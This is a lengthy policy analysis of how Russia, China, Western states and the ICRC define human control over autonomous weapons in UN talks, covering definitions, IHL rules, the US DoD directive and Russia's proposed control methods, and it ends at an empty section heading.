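# Autonomy and human control in Russian and Chinese military and legal writing on autonomous weapons

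## Autonomous weapons, human control and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Nearly all of them, including Russia and China, say that people must stay in control or at least responsible. They disagree about what control is, when a person must exercise it, and whether the existing laws of war already ensure it. The talks run by consensus, so a majority cannot outvote Russia or China. Whether states can agree on a common standard therefore depends partly on what the two governments mean by human control and what their officers and lawyers write about it at home.

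### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the name used in the UN talks), according to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's summary of governments' views. Some states borrow their wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these weapons as ones that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the system strikes if the readings match a stored "target profile", a general description of a target such as one type of military vehicle. The user knows what type of target the weapon will hit, but not which specific one, or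 exactly when or where.

With a remote-controlled weapon, a person selects the target. The pilot of an armed drone, for example, watches a video feed, picks out a particular truck and fires at it. An automatic weapon gives a fixed response to a simple trigger, as when an anti-vehicle mine explodes because something heavy enough has rolled over it. Some loitering munitions, which are drones with built-in warheads, are autonomous weapons. They circle an area until their own sensors find an object that fits the target profile, then dive on it. Others wait for an operator on the ground to find the target, so one of two nearly identical aircraft can be autonomous while the other is not.

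The boundary between automatic and autonomous weapons is contested. The ICRC counts the mine as an "unsophisticated" autonomous weapon because nobody chooses its victim. Several states told the Secretary-General that certain air and missile defences should not count because they are defensive, armies have used them for decades without legal controversy, and they run on deterministic algorithms, in which the same input always gives the same output. Whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence does not settle the question, since a weapon can act autonomously on pre-set rules without AI, according to UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office. A government that sets the threshold for autonomy high enough would leave all the weapons it already owns outside any future treaty.

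Under the ICRC's definition, autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous. The definition excludes a missile that steers itself to a target a person has chosen. It also excludes decision support systems, which are software that helps officers decide, for instance by recommending targets. Much of what Russian and Chinese officers write about AI concerns command software of this kind, and what they say about it does not necessarily apply to weapons.

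### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and diplomats often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system finds a target, selects it and fires. With a human *in* the loop, the cycle stops until a person chooses or approves the attack, as a drone pilot does. With a human *on* the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can suspend or cancel the attack. Navies use this arrangement for close-in weapon systems, which are fast-firing guns that shoot down incoming missiles. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene after activation, as with a loitering munition that has no radio link.

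In a paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2019) listed what a human on the loop needs to supervise a weapon: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control through which to do it. These conditions are hard to meet, because jamming can cut the link and a fast engagement can leave too little time. An operator who has two seconds to judge a radar track, for example, can do little to supervise the weapon.

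Campaigners and engineers also use this vocabulary differently, which causes confusion. Human Rights Watch (2016) told delegates that lethal autonomous weapons "have no humans in the loop". If a human "in the loop" is strictly one who approves every strike, that description covers supervised weapons as well as unsupervised ones. The ICRC's definition also covers both, so the ship's gun is still an autonomous weapon when it selects a target and fires by itself, even with an attentive operator. A government that promises to keep humans "in the loop" may mean approval of every strike or something much looser.

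A person in the loop may still understand or decide very little. In their replies to the Secretary-General, several states insisted that "nominal" human input, which makes no material difference to how the weapon selects and attacks targets, is not enough. The elements of human control that states named included sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings; room for the judgement the law requires; limits on targets, duration, area and scale; and the power to change the mission or switch the system off. A dissenting view was that no single standard of human control would be appropriate.

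### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and the states in the Geneva talks agree that it applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules come up repeatedly.

- **Distinction:** an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
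- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three call for judgements about a particular target at a particular time, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. The ICRC concludes that a commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. That may be possible for a weapon that reacts only to the signature of one type of enemy submarine. The ICRC's contrary example is a weapon set to hit utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, in a place where civilians are fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

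The law is unsettled on when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last moment at which a human can make the legal assessment, but acknowledges that others disagree. If the ICRC is right, a judgement made at launch must remain valid until the strike, and the longer the weapon flies, the more can change. According to the chair's summary of the 2019 talks (United Nations, 2019), some delegates held that human judgement must come close in time to the attack to be meaningful.

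Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three rules. It binds China, which joined in 1983, and Russia, which inherited the Soviet ratification of 1989, but not the United States, which signed in 1977 and never ratified. The basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still bind the United States as customary law, unwritten law arising from the consistent practice of states, though American lawyers dispute some of the protocol's details.

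Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and China must therefore conduct such reviews by treaty, while the United States conducts them under Defense Department policy. Many governments in Geneva have praised Article 36 reviews as a safeguard, but *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's account of the 2019 talks, reports several objections. Austria pointed out that each state conducts its reviews nationally and at its own discretion, so they do nothing to build an international standard. A panel of scientists added that functions that depend on machine learning are difficult to review. The ICRC is concerned about systems whose behaviour can change after activation,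 because reviewers would then have approved a weapon that no longer behaves as it did in testing.

### The convention, the expert group and the veto

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols each restrict or ban one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Supporters of new law on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol.

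Informal talks under the convention began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks since 2017. The group is open to every party to the convention, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may also take part. The parties agreed its first mandate in 2016 and deliberately made it broad and exploratory, because after three years of informal discussion they still held very different views of the problem. They later made it more specific. Under the 2021 mandate, reproduced in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), the group was to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

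Consensus means that the chair takes no vote and any party, whether a great power or not, can block a decision by objecting. The Chinese term is *xieshang yizhi*, roughly "unanimity through consultation". The United Nations' *最后报告* (2019), the official Chinese version of that year's final report, applies it to both the group's work and the adoption of its reports.

States block single words as well as whole treaties. In 2019 the American delegation, which preferred to speak of "human judgement", had the stand-alone phrase "human control" taken out of the group's report, although most states used it and earlier reports had contained it. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda of the convention's review conference on its opening day, 16 November 2026. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a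 treaty, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to opposition from the United States and Russia, among others. Agreed texts from Geneva therefore contain what no party was willing to block, which is usually less than most parties wanted.

The 11 Guiding Principles of 2019 are a good specimen. The group agreed ten of them in 2018 and added one on human–machine interaction the next year, and the parties to the convention adopted the full list that November. The principles are not a treaty, and the group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". On human responsibility, three matter most:

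- Principle (b) requires that humans keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and extends this over the weapon's entire life cycle.
- Principle (c), the late addition, provides that human–machine interaction should ensure compliance with international law. It may take various forms and come at various stages of the life cycle, depending on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.
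- Principle (d) requires accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control".

Principle (c) doesn't require a person to approve a strike, or even to be able to stop one. Governments that want a person watching every engagement can accept it, as can those that think careful design, testing and orders provide enough control. Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, made much the same complaint at the time. It said the paragraph ties human interaction to legal compliance but gives little guidance on how to ensure control, and is useful "only as a placeholder".

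The wording on responsibility is firmer, but the principles do not prohibit a state from holding a commander answerable for a weapon the commander could not stop. In 2019, delegations agreed that humans must remain responsible but disagreed over whether autonomy could produce violations for which nobody is accountable.

### What a Russian or Chinese source is worth

Evidence about Russian and Chinese thinking comes from UN papers, official doctrine, military journals and legal scholarship. A journal article by an officer is not state policy in either country, but readers often treat all these sources as official positions and so mistake an officer's forecast for a government plan.

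Working papers submitted to the UN have the clearest standing because they go in under the government's name. Russia and China each submitted one to the expert group in 2022. A working paper is not law, but it states a position that the government can expect others to quote back at it. Russia was still citing a 2024 working paper at the November 2026 conference. Diplomats write these papers for a negotiation, so they are poor evidence of what a state's forces do, though they are the best evidence of what the state will accept or refuse in Geneva.

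Russia and China differ in their official doctrine, which carries the most authority over their armed forces. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Russian and Chinese military writing from 2014 to 2024 in the original languages. Russia has a national AI strategy, updated in 2024, and its Ministry of Defence adopted a concept for the use of AI in the armed forces in 2022. China has published no strategic document on military AI. Its 2017 AI development plan mentions national defence without detailing applications, and its military strategies of 2015 and 2019 mention the subject briefly.

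China has an official theory of how war is changing. The leaders of the Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) define the prevailing "form of warfare", and the PLA bases its strategic guidelines on that definition. The current form is "informatized" war, which depends on sensors, networks and precision weapons. The next is "intelligentized" war, in which AI is central.

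When a Chinese journal author writes that war is becoming intelligentized, that is the official line, but the details usually are not. Puranen and Kukkola cite two academic writers, Hu and Sun, who expect small drone swarms to fight with their commanders increasingly out of the loop around 2050, and artificial general intelligence to command whole formations at some later date. Official sources give no date for the full arrival of intelligentized war. Textbooks such as the *Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defence University, and articles in the PLA's own newspaper are more closely tied to the PLA than papers in an academic database, but they are still not orders.

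Russian journals are a less reliable guide. Their terminology is more varied and more disputed, and Puranen and Kukkola found that the debate does not entirely match how the Ministry of Defence prepares for war. While military theorists wrote about contactless and information-led conflict, the armed forces kept planning for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. Puranen and Kukkola still treat the journals of both countries as a reflection of prevailing ideas about war, which seems fair. Readers can learn from an article what an officer can argue in print and what colleagues take seriously, but not what a weapon's software permits.

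Legal scholarship is not binding, and its only formal authority is that international courts may consult the writings of leading scholars as a secondary aid in determining the law. It is useful in practice because scholars spell out arguments that diplomats compress into a sentence. Some scholars also work close to the state. *Vestnik MGIMO*, one of the Russian journals in Puranen and Kukkola's sample, belongs to the Russian Foreign Ministry's university. Such ties make an article better evidence of official reasoning, but less useful as independent criticism.

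Rules of engagement, test results, targeting software settings and Article 36 reviews would show how much control a commander really has, but armies keep the first three secret and states have no duty to publish the reviews. Censorship also distorts what is published. Since March 2022 Russian law has made it a crime to spread what the authorities deem false information about the armed forces, and in China the Party controls the military press. The absence of published objections to an autonomous weapon is therefore weak evidence that officers have none. Published doubts deserve more weight. Russian military scholars, for example, have written about the ethical risks of AI in combat since the early 2020s.

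Translation can also cause confusion, starting with "control", the central word in the dispute. Russian has two common words for it. *Upravlenie* means directing or steering, and Puranen and Kukkola translate it as "Command and Control/Management" in the name of a military computer system. *Kontrol'* is closer to checking and oversight. If an English text uses "control" for both, readers can mistake a demand for supervision for a demand for command, or the reverse. In translations from Chinese, the ambiguous word is "intelligence". PLA theorists expect the "supremacy of intelligence" (*zhi zhi quan*) to decide future wars, by which they mean the ability to think and decide faster than the enemy, with better algorithms and data, not superior spying.

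## How Western states and the Red Cross define human control

English terms for the human role are almost as unsettled as the Russian and Chinese ones. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British Ministry of Defence has used wording close to both. The Red Cross is more concerned with which targets a weapon may attack than with the wording. Western governments also disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law, and the United States' position is closer to Russia's than to the Red Cross's.

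### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, while criticising British policy on autonomous weapons. It argued that a weapon that applies force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude the second case. The group also wanted control over individual attacks, so a general's decision to send the weapon to the front would not be enough.

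Advocates have since turned the phrase into a list of requirements. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the Geneva group that September, backs the list in the "rolling text", the draft set of elements for an instrument that the group's chair revised from 2024 to 2026. The draft's compromise term is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch asked states to keep these components of it:

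- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use meets legal and ethical requirements.
- Operational limits restrict the type of target, the duration, the area, the scale and the number of engagements.
- Only a human can change the targets or the mission parameters.
- Someone can deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Nothing here requires a person to approve each strike. A commander could launch a weapon that picks its own targets, provided the limits were tight enough and someone could shut it down. The shutdown condition is demanding, because a loitering munition with no radio link could presumably meet it only by disarming itself, for instance on a timer. Human Rights Watch also wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that to treaty negotiations.

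The case for such a requirement is mostly legal. Without this kind of control, a commander cannot make the judgements that IHL requires. But the word "meaningful" sets no threshold. The list covers the kinds of limit a state must impose, but not the maximum area or flight time. One army might let a weapon search a square kilometre for ten minutes and another might let it search a province for a week, and both could claim to comply.

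### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States had a public policy on autonomous weapons before the Geneva talks began. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has the same sentence. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then working on the revision, said the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

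The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 American white paper that describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term", because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment here means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A person can make all of those decisions before launch.

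There is a good argument for this flexibility. A ship's crew under attack by a salvo of missiles can't approve every shot, but a rule that lets the ship's gun fire without approval of each shot would be reckless in a city street. Ramos (2026) makes roughly this distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on experience as a US Army Ranger platoon leader. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground needs a human decision because a figure in a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire.

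Ramos's main example is a mistake he made in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and Ramos authorised fire at what turned out to be the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and he told the commander at once that the decision had been his. The example illustrates responsibility well, but it is weak evidence that human judgement is accurate. The US government argued in another 2018 white paper that automated target identification and engagement can hit military objectives more precisely and with less risk to civilians.

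What gives the directive practical force is its review procedure. The department classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The department defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, and calls it operator-supervised if it has a human on the loop. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts, and that it will complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. An autonomous weapon then normally needs senior approval twice:

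1. Before formal development, it needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before fielding, it needs the approval of the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman again, and of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or environment can restart the review process. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other materiel, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the department must now notify Congress within 30 days and explain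 why, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

The directive does not prohibit any weapon, though according to Lawfare many people believe it does, even inside the Defense Department. It subjects some weapons to extra scrutiny, depending on how officials classify them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that is hard to classify. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the swarm selected the targets. If the operator did, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

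Outsiders cannot check how officials settle such questions. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected mainly that the directive leaves unclear what level of judgment is appropriate and who decides. The
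 review procedure partly settles who decides, because it assigns the decision to a handful of senior officials, who make it in private.

The department did not revise the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered that it be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

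The memorandum does not make clear whether a new version of the directive would be stricter or looser. Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, which suggests lighter review. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Applied strictly to weapons, this requirement would demand more than the present directive, which allows a person to exercise all the required judgment before launch.

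A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would mitigate the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate committee's bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does not define the phrase. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover some of the decision support software that the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out.

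Staffing may matter as much as the wording of a policy. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

### British wording and the European two-tier approach

Britain has adopted the campaigners' phrase but, like the United States, lets the form of human control vary with context. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. Under the policy, that involvement can be live supervision or limits set in advance. The ministry's 2024 rules on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, call for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles call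 for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, but do not use the word "control".

The British wording usefully describes how armed forces already work, since a navy controls its missile defences mostly through their settings and only occasionally by firing them manually. But it has the same weakness as the Pentagon's wording, because the ministry that wants the weapon also decides what the context allows.

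Several continental European governments prefer a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Anand and Puscas record that France and Germany proposed an outline in 2021 that states would implement through national measures. In 2022, France and Germany joined Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a paper that set out the two tiers. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other autonomous weapons so that people keep appropriate control and remain accountable.

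The two-tier approach lets governments ban the extreme case without first agreeing how much control is enough, and lets armies keep the defensive systems they rely on. But the first tier may cover almost no weapons. Someone activates every weapon, and few generals want one that escapes the chain of command, so supporters of the ban would give up very little. Governments would argue mainly over the second tier, which again uses the word "appropriate".

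In 2025 Western governments and their allies split into two groups of equal size. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, lists a working paper on the "human element" from 11 European states: Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The paper's title avoids a choice between "judgement" and "control".

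Another 11 states sponsored a set of draft articles: Australia, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. No state sponsored both papers, and each group includes members of NATO and the European Union. The draft articles also contain prohibitions, but these are "on the basis of international humanitarian law", according to their title. A government that supports prohibitions may therefore want only a clearer statement of what the law already forbids, rather than new law.

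### The Red Cross: limits on targets

The ICRC wants rules that go beyond existing law. Since 2021 it has called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with strict limits on all others. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC accepts the chair's draft as "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It proposes two additions and urges states to preserve the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires, its detailed measures on human judgement and control, and its requirements for realistic testing and predictable performance.

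One rule proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Soldiers who are lawful targets become protected when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violating the law. It also expects such weapons to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, which are allowed to use force only when absolutely necessary.

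The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. IHL also permits attacks on civilian objects that have become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, but these can become civilian again before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. A tank is much less likely to change status in that time. The chair's drafts of May and December 2025 still contained this restriction, but the draft report of July 2026 did not.

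Both additions reduce how much a commander has to predict when activating a weapon. They would outlaw a drone that finds and attacks infantry by itself, but they do not require a person to approve each strike, so a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would remain lawful.

The ICRC's proposals would constrain militaries considerably. Many forces fight from pickup trucks and ordinary buildings, which are military objectives only because of how they are used, and soldiers are normally lawful targets. The ICRC describes its proposals as "additional and complementary to existing IHL", and a government satisfied with existing law would refuse them for that reason. The ICRC answers that a text that merely restates the law would omit important safeguards for civilians.

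### Vague terms and the case for existing law

Just Security points out that neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate human judgment" has an agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the second term, which is their own, was deliberately vague. Russia rejects such terms altogether and can fairly ask how anyone would verify compliance with them.

The law of war already relies on vague terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", so vagueness alone does not rule out a term for human control. But those words have gained some meaning through decades of use by commanders and courts and in military manuals, while the terms for human control have no comparable history. If each government interprets "context-appropriate" for itself, the phrase will permit whatever that government already does.

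The United States and Russia both hold that existing law is largely sufficient, which is a more serious difficulty for the idea of a Western position. The US government does not support a ban. According to Anand and Puscas, in March 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing non-binding principles and good practices that each state would implement "as appropriate" in its own system. Britain separately proposed a manual on how IHL applies to these weapons.

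The Pentagon has taken a similar position at home. It adopted a policy that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, Arms Control Today reports. In effect, suppliers could not impose limits stricter than the law. In February and March 2026, the department took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

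Unlike Russia, the United States has a published procedure in which named offices must approve a weapon and Congress can ask questions. The defense secretary must tell Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other countries cannot enforce these obligations because they are under American law, and the United States could loosen the directive without consulting any other government.

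## Russia at the United Nations: existing law is enough and each state decides how to keep control

Russia considers existing law sufficient, so it has opposed both a treaty and a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and it calls even talks on "rules of behaviour" premature. It accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how. Russia argues this most fully in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General on LAWS, its 2025 submission on military AI, and a position paper it wrote in June 2026 for UN consultations on military AI. The three papers share much of their wording.

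### The case for existing law

Russia starts from the premise that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which nobody in Geneva disputes. A deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful whatever weapon is used. Russia wrote in June 2026 that the law's requirements "apply to humans rather than to machines". In Russia's view, machines therefore need no rules of their own, and the person who must obey the law is whoever plans the operation and decides whether and how to use the weapon.

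On this view, anyone who wants a new prohibition must show that existing law fails to prevent some harm, and Russia sees no "convincing reasons" to think it does. Russia adds that states cannot sensibly restrict a class of weapon they have not defined. It also does not accept that "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" can justify a ban by themselves. These phrases come from the Martens Clause, which a Russian delegate introduced into the laws of war in 1899. In November 2024 Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on LAWS. The Russian delegate complained that the text dwelt on "challenges" and "concerns" when such weapons also have advantages (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024).

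Russia relies on Article 36 reviews for new weapons. In a March 2019 working paper, which the United Nations published in Russian and English, it described a state-wide system that checks prototypes at every stage of development and continues to check weapons in service. Russia points out that Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or oblige states to publish their results. It rejects a common mandatory procedure but would exchange good practice voluntarily, within the limits set by national security and trade secrets.

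The campaign group Article 36 objected to this starting point in its 2019 comments on the guiding principle that IHL applies to LAWS. It said the sentence "adds nothing", since IHL covers any weapon used in armed conflict. It also said the principle narrows the discussion by leaving out human rights law, which governs force outside armed conflict, for instance by police. Russia wants human rights law left out. In June 2026 it called the subject "counterproductive", because states already dispute how the two bodies of law relate to each other.

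Russia's premise is true, but it leaves open how a commander is to make the judgements that IHL requires about a target the weapon has not yet selected.

### What the definition leaves out

Russia defines LAWS as "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". This definition excludes ordnance, crewed systems and any system that involves an operator from the discussion.

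The term "fully autonomous" excludes the weapons that armies already have. Russia calls these "highly automated" and argues that automation makes them accurate enough to comply with IHL, and that states should therefore not single them out for restrictions. In 2019 it expressly excluded uncrewed aircraft, which it classed as highly automated. An air defence battery running in automatic mode would presumably also count as highly automated.

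The phrase "other than ordnance" may matter more. The Russian text of the 2019 paper uses *boepripasy* (munitions), which is also the noun in the Russian term for loitering munitions, *barrazhiruyushchie boepripasy*. The exclusion therefore appears to cover a loitering munition that chooses its own target, which is one of the clearest cases of an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. It would also cover homing missiles and mines.

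The phrase "without any involvement of the operator" is harder to interpret. It must refer to what happens after launch, because Russia also writes about the official who assigns LAWS their missions. But Russia wants a human operator or a higher-level system to be able to intervene in the mission. If an operator's intervention counts as involvement, the weapon stops being a LAWS as soon as the operator uses the control that Russia recommends.

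In one respect the definition is wider than the ICRC's. It includes "support missions", so a crewless truck that carries ammunition could qualify, and it does not mention target selection. Russia left target selection out deliberately, arguing in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) that a definition based on identifying targets and giving the command to fire would cover existing weapons. It argued that such a definition would also suggest that people should take these functions back from machines, which it called "hardly a promising approach".

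Russia's definition makes it easy to maintain that LAWS do not exist. Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017) quotes Russia's paper for the expert group's first session, which named "the lack of working samples" as the main problem in the discussion. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, found this incongruous because Russian companies were then advertising such weapons. Kalashnikov, for example, was marketing systems that it said could aim and fire autonomously. Russia could answer that none of these products was fully autonomous by its definition. That may be correct, but a rule using that definition would then not cover any of them.

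### Eight methods of control

Russia describes human control as an important constraint on LAWS, then says that its "specific forms and methods" should remain at each state's discretion and that a state can ensure it "by means other than direct control". The 2024 paper lists eight methods. Russia does not explain how they work, but the reasoning is mostly easy to supply:

1. Greater reliability and fault tolerance. A weapon that rarely malfunctions does what its commander planned, and a fault-tolerant one copes when a part fails, for example by returning to base after losing satellite navigation.
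2. Limits on types of target. The weapon stores the profiles of, say, radars and rocket launchers and ignores everything else.
3. Limits on duration, area and scale. A timer, a map boundary or a cap on the number of shots restricts the damage if something goes wrong.
4. Timely intervention and deactivation. An operator or another system can interrupt the mission.
5. Testing in a real operating environment. Smoke, mud and jamming expose faults that a firing range hides, so the commander has a better idea of what to expect.
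6. Restricting use to people who have mastered the procedures.
7. Checks on the production of parts and of the finished weapon. Inspectors can catch a defective or sabotaged component before it reaches a unit.
8. Checks on dismantling and disposal, so that nobody recovers a discarded weapon and uses it outside the chain of command.

Much of Russia's list overlaps with the one Human Rights Watch defends, but Human Rights Watch requires a weapon to meet all of its items. Russia writes that control "can be exercised" by its eight methods, and in June 2026 it introduced them as "possible methods". Under this wording, a state could choose reliable components, good training and careful factory inspection, skip the rest, and say that it had kept human control.

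The 2019 paper uses *kontrol'* (oversight) for human control and *upravlenie* (steering) for the weapon's own control system. Inspecting weapons at the factory is a form of *kontrol'*, although it seems an odd form of human control to an English reader. Russian diplomats may therefore be promising to supervise the weapon throughout its life, while Western readers expect someone to be directing it.

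In 2018, Russia gave its clearest reason for accepting indirect control. Russia argued that a machine follows algorithms set by people when it identifies a target and gives the command to fire, so the shot already results from a human decision. It added that machines perform these functions better than people under certain conditions, in which case direct human control could make the attack less accurate. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako's analysis for the Lieber Institute, interprets Russia's position as meaning that people keep control through mission planning and the authority to abort.

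This argument has some merit. People still consider a gunner to have control over a shell, even though the gunner cannot recall it after firing. But the gunner knows roughly where the shell will land, whereas the planner of an autonomous mission knows roughly where the weapon will strike only if the search is short and the area small. Russia's list gives no maximum for either.

### The upper-level control system

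In its 2019, 2024 and 2025 papers, Russia writes that the weapon's control system should provide for intervention "by a human operator or the upper-level control system". Either may change the weapon's mode of operation, which includes switching it off partly or completely.

Russia does not define the upper-level control system. It could be a headquarters whose officers can overrule the operator below them, in which case a person would still intervene. But Russia lists it as an alternative to a human operator, so software would apparently qualify. In a drone swarm, for instance, a coordinating computer might detect that one aircraft has crossed the boundary and order it to land.

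Such a safeguard could be useful because software reacts faster than a person, can watch a hundred aircraft at once, and needs no radio link to a distant operator if it flies with the swarm. But Russia counts it towards *human* control, so under this wording a weapon that only another machine can stop satisfies the condition. Deactivation is also only one change of mode. If the upper-level system can also switch a drone from observation to attack, software could start the violence, and this would still count as control.

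Elsewhere in the 2024 paper, Russia is stricter and lists continuous monitoring by an operator and emergency termination "by operator's command" among measures that "could be effective" in reducing risk. These measures are close to what Western engineers call a human on the loop, but Russia presents them as good practice rather than a condition of use.

The June 2026 paper omits the sentence about the upper-level system and mentions only "timely intervention and deactivation", without specifying who intervenes. Russia probably left the sentence out for brevity, since it also did so in 2021 and restored the sentence in 2024, and the June paper refers readers to the 2025 submission for Russia's principles.

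### Objections to Western terms

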